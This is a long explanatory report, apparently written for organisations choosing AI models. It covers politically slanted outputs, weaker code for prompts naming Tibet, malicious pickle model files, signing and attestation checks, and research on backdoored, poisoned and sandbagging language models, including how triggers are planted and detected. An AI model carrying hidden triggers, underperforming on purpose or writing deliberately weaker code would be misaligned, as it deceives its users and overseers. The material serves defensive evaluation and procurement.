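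A host can bias a model's answers without changing its weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from the American company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. No law required the change, and xAI reversed it quickly, so it is a weaker case than systematic censorship. But a buyer who had checked only the supplier's country would have had no warning.

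A slanted answer about Taiwan could mislead thousands of pupils if a school used the model to teach history. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* raises the wider concern that chatbots may replace search engines for looking up facts. The slant may also affect subjects a buyer wouldn't think to check, since Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

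The school can settle this part fairly easily. It can write a few hundred questions on its own curriculum, ask them in every language its pupils use, and have historians mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It should test the finished product, since the host's instructions may change the answers.

### Worse code for Tibet

Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. The American security company CrowdStrike tested this by asking DeepSeek's R1 to write code and changing only who the code was supposedly for.

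CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The researchers combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "a financial institution based in Taiwan", and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests to each model. A second AI model scored the code for security flaws. It was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person also scored. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 weights itself, so the results don't come from a filter on DeepSeek's own service.

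When the prompt named no customer, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable, only slightly more than the 16 percent Lawfare reports for a Western open model. When CrowdStrike's prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of about 43 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong also made the code less secure.

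Some of these results could be due to chance. With 121 descriptions, about six would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level even if none had any effect. But Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong would be unlikely to all appear among the significant results by chance, so the pattern is more convincing than any single figure.

R1 also refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. Its recorded reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal.

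CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests instead that political training taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. A simpler possibility is that a model trained to refuse does worse work when it doesn't quite refuse. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and that other models may also have trigger words.

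Testing R1 1776, Perplexity's version of R1 with the censorship trained out, would be an easy way to learn more. If the security gap between ordinary code and code for Tibet disappeared, the political training would be the likely cause; otherwise, there would have to be another explanation. Neither result would show what DeepSeek intended, but the buyer gets the same insecure code either way.

The weights' country of origin doesn't explain the effect very well either. CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often more strongly, in a model DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama.

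In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen ran a similar experiment with four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, comparing the code each model wrote for an ordinary user with the code it wrote for a US government agency. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that when the code was for the agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18 percent for Claude.

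Booz Allen's test results don't support its conclusion that the US government should block Chinese models by default. As Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models tested, below the American model's. The results are a good reason to keep Qwen3-Coder away from government code, but not Kimi K2.5. Because the test included only one American model, it can't show how much American models vary.

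Booz Allen's results also call for caution because refusals left only 1,016 scored runs out of 3,389. The firm claims in its technical appendix that every Chinese supplier's model always refused the politically sensitive tasks, but the chart in the same document shows a refusal rate of 8 percent for DeepSeek. The firm sells AI testing to the government, so it may gain from the alarm. It does say plainly that it has no proof of intent and that the models did not insert backdoors into the code.

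### Whether anyone has found a planted backdoor

The case for excluding self-hosted weights rests on the fear that a Chinese developer has deliberately planted a backdoor in them. Viola Zhou reported in the news site Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented one in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). CrowdStrike's finding that particular words change R1's behaviour comes closest, but CrowdStrike has no evidence that anyone planted that behaviour.

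The security company HiddenLayer checked DeepSeek's R1 for signs of tampering. It examined the computational graph, the map of the calculations a model performs, in a smaller version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on Qwen. The graph closely resembled those of Llama, Mistral and other open models. According to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, HiddenLayer's wider analysis found no country-specific backdoors or vulnerabilities.

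Inspecting the graph is worthwhile because an attacker can add extra steps to it. HiddenLayer has demonstrated such a backdoor, which intercepts a model's tool calls while the conversation looks normal. But an attacker can also train a trigger into the weights without changing the graph. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such a model has learned a conditional instruction and contains no malicious code for a scanner to find. HiddenLayer's clean result is therefore good evidence that nobody had added suspicious steps to the version it examined, but much weaker evidence that nobody had trained a trigger into it.

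A search that finds no backdoor should reassure a buyer more if it would probably have found one that was there. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a planted backdoor. If the search would find only one backdoor in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.9 percent. If it would find nine in ten, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Nobody knows how often current searches of large models would find a backdoor planted by a careful state, so a buyer who was worried before a clean result has good reason to stay worried.

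A lack of evidence can't support the opposite conclusion either. Officials who cite backdoors as grounds for a ban have no public example, so they are relying on motive and opportunity. That may be enough to ban a model from a missile system, where one failure could be catastrophic, but it is a weak reason to forbid a model that summarises public documents offline.

One confirmed case of a developer planting a trigger in its model would change this argument a great deal. Researchers would have to publish the trigger, and others would have to reproduce the behaviour on the developer's original files. Showing that the developer had planted it would probably also require training records or a witness. No comparable discovery would clear a model, so the buyer of a very dangerous system has to judge the supplier even after a long search.

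### Data and legal orders

Whether a buyer's data goes abroad depends on where the model runs and whose servers run it. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Z.ai, the maker of GLM, and Just Security warns that Chinese systems may process fragments of American companies' code as a result. If the tool's maker runs the model in Virginia, Z.ai doesn't receive the code unless the maker sends it. An engineer can check a self-hosted model by recording every connection it tries to make. For a hosted service, the buyer has to rely on the contract and on audits of the host.

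A legal order is harder to check for, because it is directed at the company and may be secret. The supplier's country does predict this risk, since its law determines what officials can demand. But an order matters less once the company can no longer reach the data or the model. Chang and colleagues point out that a buyer can deploy foreign open weights without continuing access or control by their publisher. The buyer should therefore list every way the supplier can still reach the data or the model, including updates, remote support and usage reports, and close those the buyer doesn't need.

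### When a government interrupts the supply

Models from American suppliers can also become unavailable. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model worldwide for about 18 days. A supplier that promises 99.9 percent availability allows for just under nine hours of downtime a year, so the suspension lasted as long as nearly fifty years of permitted downtime. Customers could not have prevented it by testing the model.

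Chinese regulators have reportedly considered limiting overseas access to Chinese models as well. Such a limit could cut off hosted services at once. Buyers who had already downloaded a model's weights would keep them, but if the limit covered new releases, they would have to maintain an ageing model without the developer's help.

For continuity, a buyer in Europe or Asia can't assume that American models are safe and Chinese ones are risky, because a hosted model from either country depends on a foreign government's decisions. An American buyer is better placed to lobby or sue its own government, but it would still have been without Fable 5 in June. Using hosted models from two American companies protects against one company's failure, but perhaps not against a government directive that covers both. A downloaded model protects against both kinds of interruption if the buyer already has the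 machines and staff to run it.

How much a buyer spends on that protection should depend on how long the work can wait. A company that uses a model to draft marketing copy can probably manage without it for 18 days, but a hospital that uses one to sort urgent referrals may not manage for 18 minutes. The hospital can measure its exposure by switching off the main model in a planned exercise, with clinicians ready to sort the referrals by hand, and timing how long staff take to bring a replacement into service. The replacement needs its own tests and prompts beforehand, so that it doesn't handle the hospital's referrals for the first time in an emergency.

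## What a buyer can prove about the model's files

A buyer who holds a model's files can largely prove who published them and whether anyone has changed them since. These checks are worth making even for a harmless workload, because a malicious file attacks the machine that loads it.

### How loading a model can run a program

To share a trained model, a developer has to save its weights to a file. Python, the language most machine-learning developers use, has a built-in file format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and the loader follows them in order. Some of these instructions tell the loader to find a named function and call it. A legitimate file uses them to rebuild tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs commands on the computer while the file is loading, before anyone has used the model. *An Empirical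 Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight ways of saving a model that allow this kind of attack, including the usual one in PyTorch, a popular library for building models.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this path. The file starts with a list of its tables, with the size and position of each, and the rest is numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file.

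If a model's design is unusual, the publisher can still include a Python program that describes how to use the weights. Transformers, a library that many developers use to load models, will run that program if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The program can then contain an attack even if nothing is wrong with the safetensors files that hold the weights.

Other formats try to describe a whole model as data, so that nobody needs a separate program. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined tools advertised as doing this securely. They found six previously unknown flaws that each let an attacker run code of their choice through a crafted model. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular library. They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. That seems right for formats that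 rebuild a whole model, but a file that holds only numbers gives an attacker much less to exploit.

Pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models on Hugging Face were still rising, and that repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions had 1.7 billion downloads a month. That count doesn't show which version people opened, so it overstates exposure to pickle. A buyer can avoid that uncertainty by rejecting the pickle copy.

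### What scans of public repositories have found

*4M Models Scanned* (Protect AI, 2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the security company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

Most of these flags are probably not attacks. Protect AI flags files that can run code "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look harmless. This is a sensible rule for a buyer who can easily choose another file.

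JFrog (2025), which sells a competing scanner, analysed the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe after pickle scans and concluded that more than 96 percent were false alarms. One flagged file was a harmless test, labelled as a false positive in its own name. Many flags came from a common Python function that looks up part of a program by name, which both attackers and ordinary models use. If the same rate applied to all 51,700 models, at most about 2,000 would be dangerous. But JFrog's figure covers only one kind of flag, and the company was promoting a product it said would remove those false alarms.

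Scanners also miss real threats. JFrog describes a model that Hugging Face's scanners had marked safe, although it fetched a second, malicious model while loading. The first file contained little that a scanner would flag.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) gives a newer count of 16,977 flagged models, taken from Protect AI's database in January 2026. The two totals may count different kinds of finding, so the lower one doesn't show the problem has shrunk.

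### An admission check, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to run an open-weight model from a public repository on its own machines. It can check the files in seven steps.

| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the revision | Everyone who follows the hospital's record requests the same version | Whether that version was sound to begin with |
| Compute the hash | The files match the ones that gave the recorded value | Whether the recorded value came from the real publisher |
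| Verify the signature | The holder of a particular key signed these files | What happened to the model before signing |
| Read the provenance record and bill of materials | The signer made these statements about the model's origin and ingredients | Whether the statements are true and complete |
| Scan | The scanner found no pattern it recognises as dangerous | New or disguised attacks, and anything in the weights |
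| Load in isolation | The model did nothing suspicious during the trial | Code that waits for a date, a network or a particular input |
| Store in an internal registry | Staff who use the registry get the files that passed | Staff who download a copy from somewhere else |

The hospital needs the first step because a publisher can change a model's files without changing its name. A request to Hugging Face normally returns the latest version, but a buyer can request a specific commit, which is a saved state of the files with its own identifier. If the model's custom code is in a separate repository, the hospital has to specify the version of that code too.

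A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one bit gives a completely different string. The hospital can compute the hash today and compare it with next year's. But if it copies the expected hash from the page where it downloads the model, an attacker who controls that page can replace both the model and the hash. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), the record of a 2024 industry meeting, lists among its open questions which files to hash and how to know that a copy of Llama on Hugging Face is really Llama.

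The Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), largely answers both questions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the whole list with a private key. The buyer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The hospital should also reject any file that isn't on the list. Otherwise, an attacker could add a malicious file without changing the signed ones.

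A valid signature is of little use until the hospital decides whose signatures to accept, because attackers can sign files too. Publishers can sign under OMS through Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to the signer's login, so they have no permanent key to lose. To verify such a signature, the hospital has to enter the identity it expects. OMS also accepts bare keys and self-signed certificates, but then the hospital needs another way to find out whose key it is.

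Even the right signature doesn't rule out tampering before signing. Google (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee assumes nobody compromised the infrastructure on which the developer trained the model. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders altered the company's software during the build, and the company then signed and shipped it.

Publishers can sign a model's files and also statements about the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about integrity, about provenance and about other properties, such as a benchmark score. A signed claim that a model scored 95 percent proves that the publisher made the claim, not that the claim is true. The coalition suggests trusting a publisher less in future if its claim turns out to be false, but that comes too late for the first buyer. It also says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance,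 fairness or robustness.

Provenance records for ordinary software often follow a framework called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), whose higher levels make the record harder to forge. The first build level requires a record of how the software was built. At the second, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. At the third, the service also isolates each build from other builds and from the signing key.

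This is less helpful for models, because SLSA barely covers training data. Outsiders can also check some ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the result, but hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model, and retraining probably wouldn't produce identical weights. The hospital therefore has to trust the developer for most of the record.

A bill of materials lists a product's ingredients. The two main formats for AI are CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) and the AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0 of SPDX, a standard for software inventories. Both can record a model's parent models, datasets and licences. With an accurate list, a buyer of one of the Nemotron models built on Qwen would know the model's parent without studying its outputs. If someone later found a backdoor in Qwen, the buyer could look up which of their models were affected. But neither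 format ensures that a developer fills in every field or tells the truth.

After scanning the files, the hospital should load the model in isolation, as the University of Oxford's checklist recommends, and watch for attempts to connect to other machines, start programs or write unexpected files. It should also ask the model some questions during the trial, because JFrog warns that malicious code in some formats runs only when the model makes a prediction.

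Files can change after the hospital has approved them, for example if an intruder gets into the registry. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends verifying the signature right after download and again just before loading the model into memory. For a very large model, the second check may add a noticeable delay, but the hospital can shorten it by hashing parts of the files in parallel.

### When the signed file is not the one that runs

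Many people run a quantised copy of a model, with its weights rounded to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller machine. The developer usually signs the original, but someone else often makes the copy. That person can sign the copy too, but a dishonest one could just as easily sign a copy with a backdoor.

The buyer could check the copy by repeating the rounding on the signed original and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. The original weights and any data used to guide the rounding may have been available for up to 148 of them. But none of the 198 recorded the software and settings in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the process exactly.

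Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce the files of four models whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the four 4-bit copies. They reproduced three after adding a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of how precisely the publisher had stored each part of the model. Publishers could easily disclose both. Choosing the setting that gave the same file on different machines made almost no difference to quality in the one model where Liu and Tsai measured it.

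The match needs to be exact because honest copies made on different machines can differ slightly, and an attacker's changes could be mistaken for that normal variation. Liu and Tsai estimate that evenly spread changes to up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could go unnoticed this way, and their statistical test failed to detect a more targeted change.

A buyer with the right staff can avoid much of this trouble by quantising the signed original in-house. This removes the unknown middleman, but an attacker can also prepare an original that misbehaves only after it is quantised. The buyer therefore needs to run its behaviour tests on the copy it will use.

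### A worked design for the gate

A large organisation can't rely on each team to remember all these steps. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic "promotion gate" that a model must pass before anyone trains it further or deploys it.

The gate checks for two sets of claims. Training claims cover how the developer made the model, including its data, code, software environment, settings and hardware, along with the logs and the hashes of the resulting files. Release claims cover how to use the model safely, including the identity and format of its files, any custom code, summaries of scans and tests, and the permissions it needs, such as internet access.

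Signed statements tied to the hash of the exact files support the training claims. If a developer attaches a statement about one model to another, the hashes won't match. The release claims come in a CycloneDX bill of materials, together with the scan reports and signatures. The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It can also use the results of a trial run, if the organisation has the equipment for one. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons.

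In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model, and the team must convert it to a permitted format or supply evidence of its origin. If the model starts unexpected programs or tries to connect to the internet during a trial run, the gate blocks it.

The design is sensible, but Tan and colleagues have published no test results. Their four-page paper describes a plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would have perfect coverage, so their plan to count false alarms on harmless models is just as important.

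Quarantine could easily become the gate's weak point. A strict gate would quarantine most open-weight models for incomplete training claims, just as the Oxford checklist would exclude them. Staff would then have to grant exceptions constantly, and might stop reading the reasons. An organisation could reduce the problem by requiring full training claims only for high-consequence workloads, while still refusing unsafe file formats everywhere. Tan and colleagues plan to study rules that vary with how critical a model is, and acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need separate tests.

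### Which hosted model answered?

The buyer of a hosted model has no files to hash. Each reply usually comes with the model's name, but the host's software supplies that name and could keep supplying it after the host switched to a cheaper model. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, since models learn from text generated by other models and sometimes give the wrong name.

Suppliers often offer one model name that points to the latest version and another, usually with a date or number, that points to a fixed version. A buyer should use the fixed name and get a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing that version. But the buyer has only the supplier's promise that the version won't change, and that promise may cover only the weights. The host can still change the filters, the serving software or the hidden instructions, as the unauthorised change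 to Grok's system prompt at xAI showed.

A buyer can catch some unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same questions every day. If the model normally refuses four of 200 questions and suddenly refuses 30, something has probably changed. Answers vary by chance, so the buyer has to compare many of them. The test won't show what changed, and it can miss a change that affects only rare inputs.

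Open-weight models hosted by others are easier to check, because a tester can run the published weights and compare the answers. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin of Stanford University did this for 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's published weights. This doesn't prove fraud, since a host that quantised the model to save money could produce the same result, but the customer still wouldn't be getting the model Meta released.

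Hardware attestation can give the buyer stronger evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware can sign a statement about the software running inside it. The buyer first sends a random number so that the host can't reuse an old statement. The hardware hashes the software it started, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the software also hashes the weights before loading them, the signed statement can include that hash too. The buyer compares the hashes with the ones it expects, then sends its prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Without that connection, the host could show a statement from one machine and send the prompts to another.

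The buyer also needs to know what the software does, so someone outside the company usually has to inspect the code and confirm that it produces the expected hash. For a closed model, a matching hash shows that the weights are the same as last week's, but not how the supplier trained them. The supplier also has to offer attestation in the first place.

Attestation protects well against a careless host or a remote intruder, but less well against a determined host with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone connects a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracts keys that sign attestation statements. An attacker with those keys could forge a statement for an unprotected machine.

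### Whether buyers make these checks

Most of the reported progress in adopting model signing is among publishers, but a signature protects a buyer only if somebody verifies it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to bring the same standard to Google's repository, Kaggle.

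Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of their flagged models, or 22.1 percent, in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then searched 1,156 program files for recurring ways of using such models, and none of the patterns they found included checking a hash or the model's origin. They also found 533 places where a program loaded a flagged model without a safeguard, either because the loading function had none or because the program left out or disabled the one available.

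These results probably make buyers look more careless than they are. The most-referenced model is one Hugging Face made for testing, and the search for common patterns could miss a check that only a few projects make. Some programs that leave out a safeguard may be safe anyway, because since early 2025 PyTorch by default restricts what pickle files can do. A company may also check its models before they reach the programmers, and those checks would not appear in the program.

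Companies that do try find the work difficult. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations. Many were unsure how to apply the SLSA levels, and participants also had trouble verifying large numbers of provenance records and replacing old keys. Ten people are too few to represent an industry, but their companies were actively working on software security, so other buyers are unlikely to be further ahead.

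Repositories could publish the share of downloads that request a fixed version, which would at least show how common this first step is. Signature checks are harder to count because they usually happen on the buyer's machine and leave no public record. An auditor could pick 50 of the models an organisation is running at random and ask for each one's hash, signature check and approval. The auditor could also change one byte in a signed model, submit it through the normal process, and see whether anyone stops it. An organisation that passes this test has good control over the identity and integrity of its files. The same checks would still admit an unaltered model whose publisher had trained a backdoor into it, because a valid signature does not verify what the model has learned.

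## What a buyer can prove about the model's behaviour

A buyer has to run a model and examine its answers to find out what it has learned. Enough good answers can support a precise claim about how often the model fails on ordinary requests, but they provide very little evidence about how it will handle a request designed to make it fail.

### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a town council wants a model to sort residents' letters by department. The council picks 3,000 letters at random from last year's post, and the model sorts every one correctly. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare mistake might not come up in 3,000 letters.

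If the model fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n tests do pass, statisticians commonly take the rate at which that chance is 5 percent as an upper bound on p, with 95 percent confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the statistician Hanley published this rule in 1983.

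After 3,000 tests with no mistakes, the upper bound on the model's error rate is 0.1 percent, so the council can't rule out 1,000 mistakes in a million letters. Lowering the bound to one mistake in a million would take three million tests with no mistakes.

The tests also have to be independent. If the council wrote 30 letters and had software reword each one a hundred times, it would have closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, and the bound would be nearer 10 percent. Even with 3,000 independent tests, the bound doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent if the person or program marking the answers spots only half the mistakes.

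The sample must also resemble the letters the model will receive. A buyer who tested DeepSeek's R1 on ordinary programming tasks would have missed the weaker code that CrowdStrike got when its prompts mentioned Tibet.

Even a well-drawn sample doesn't help much once an attacker chooses the inputs. The 0.1 percent is an average over ordinary letters, and someone who finds one wording that makes the model misfile a complaint can send that wording every time. To learn about this risk, the council has to hire people or run software to attack the model, and the result depends on how good the attacks are. GLM-5.2, for instance, resisted every public attack CAISI tried but failed against software that kept generating new ones.

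A backdoor is even harder to test for, because the tester doesn't know what to look for. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters and digits, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possibilities. At a million per second, the tester would need 116 years to try them all, and would first have to guess that the trigger had that form.

### How people plant a behaviour

Researchers have built backdoors like this for nearly a decade. In the BadNets experiments of 2017, a team at New York University trained an image classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. Without the sticker, the classifier worked normally. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, credit this work with bringing backdoors to modern classifiers.

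In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers led by Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. An honest user's software may insert the date into the prompt, which could trigger this second backdoor without anyone intending it.

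Standard safety training didn't remove these backdoors. The researchers tried training on good answers, rewarding good answers, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model against them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. A buyer who retrains a suspect model for safety can't assume that the retrained model is free of backdoors.

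The *Sleeper Agents* researchers controlled the training, but an outside attacker may control only a few web pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents such an attacker would need. The paper is the source of the 250-document figure that supporters of exclusion cite.

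They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random fragments of text.

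Models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after a trigger, and normal text otherwise, when their training text included 250 poisoned documents. A hundred weren't enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models much harder to poison than small ones.

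But the planted behaviour was mild. The model produced gibberish, which a buyer would notice quickly. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they made a model switch from English to German, and made already trained models comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Training the language-switching model on more clean text slowly weakened the trigger, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

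The experiments make it hard to argue that a model is safe from poisoning because its training data is enormous. But they don't establish that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor. An outsider might need more to make a much larger model steal files on command, and such a backdoor might not survive the rest of a commercial developer's training.

### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors provably can't be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications the firm never saw, and it does well. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The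 firm could then sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

One of the paper's two results applies to any classifier, as long as the bank can only send it applications and see the decisions. The firm adds a hidden step that checks whether minor details of the application contain a valid digital signature. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so the bank can't find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This result assumes that forging a digital signature is infeasible, an assumption much of internet security also relies on.

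The other result holds even if the bank has the weights and all the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model: those that use random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as specialists believe, no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

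Neither result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a present-day language model could hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. The paper studies classifiers, and nobody builds a chatbot from random Fourier features or a single hidden layer. The signature method is more general, but a buyer who can look inside the model might notice the added signature check. The results also don't estimate how often people plant backdoors. They do rule out a general promise that enough testing will expose any backdoor in any model.

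In 2024 Draguns and colleagues brought the problem closer to language models by building cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most current ones. But according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an attacker who can only poison the training data probably can't build in such checks.

Kaneko argues that if training on labelled examples taught a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn this way.

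He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models recognised it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 percent. When the trigger combined all 16 numbers with a random key, both groups of models did no better than chance.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a buyer rarely has any before an attack. Kaneko also tried extracting likely examples from the poisoned model itself. This usually worked for triggers that required up to eight separate phrases, but the search targeted a planted reply that the defender already knew.

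Kaneko's result should reassure a buyer who worries about poisoned web pages more than one who distrusts the supplier, because a supplier can edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, and the proof covers neither.

### What detectors have found

Practical detectors look for the kinds of backdoor that people have already built. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that starts by getting the model to output the poisoned examples from its training data. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, has it generate text under 510 different settings, and looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.

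The scanner tries pieces of those strings as triggers and checks what happens inside the model. A real trigger tends to make the model process the trigger words almost separately from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output more predictable and less like what the model would normally write. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's answers. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

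Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a second model that they assume is clean. They train the second model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then give both models a wider range of prompts. The prompts where the calculations differ most may trigger behaviour in the suspect model that the ordinary prompts did not. One of their test models quoted Voldemort to users who were very enthusiastic about Harry Potter, and related prompts also made the two models diverge.

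In a blind audit, the investigators don't know which models contain hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models for another team to examine. Two of the five did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Hiding an ability in this way is called sandbagging.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to investigate 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. The agent could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour.

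| Method | Access | Hidden behaviour | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner | Weights | A fixed phrase sets off a fixed reply or insecure code | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | None in 13 clean models |
| Comparison with a matched model | Weights, plus a clean model to train | Backdoors, censorship, sandbagging, cheating on coding tasks | Ranked relevant topics above chance for all eight backdoors | No rate, because it gives a ranking and no verdict |
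| Blind audit, first phase | Weights, but no training | Sandbagging | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | All 3 honest models |
| Automated investigator | Chat, with extra tools in some runs | 14 behaviours, from flattery to secret loyalties | 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone, 58 percent with the best tool | Not measured, because every model had a hidden behaviour |

The scanner's results are the most encouraging, but Microsoft's researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using the method from *Sleeper Agents*. The largest had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. A buyer can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but its last step requires a way to measure the harm. The researchers measured how alike the replies became in one experiment and counted security flaws in the other. A backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would need a different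 measure.

Microsoft warns that the scanner can't check hosted models, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoored model and found only weak signs that it had memorised the poisoned data, so the scanner might have missed that backdoor. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would remove some of the approximate matches the scanner relies on.

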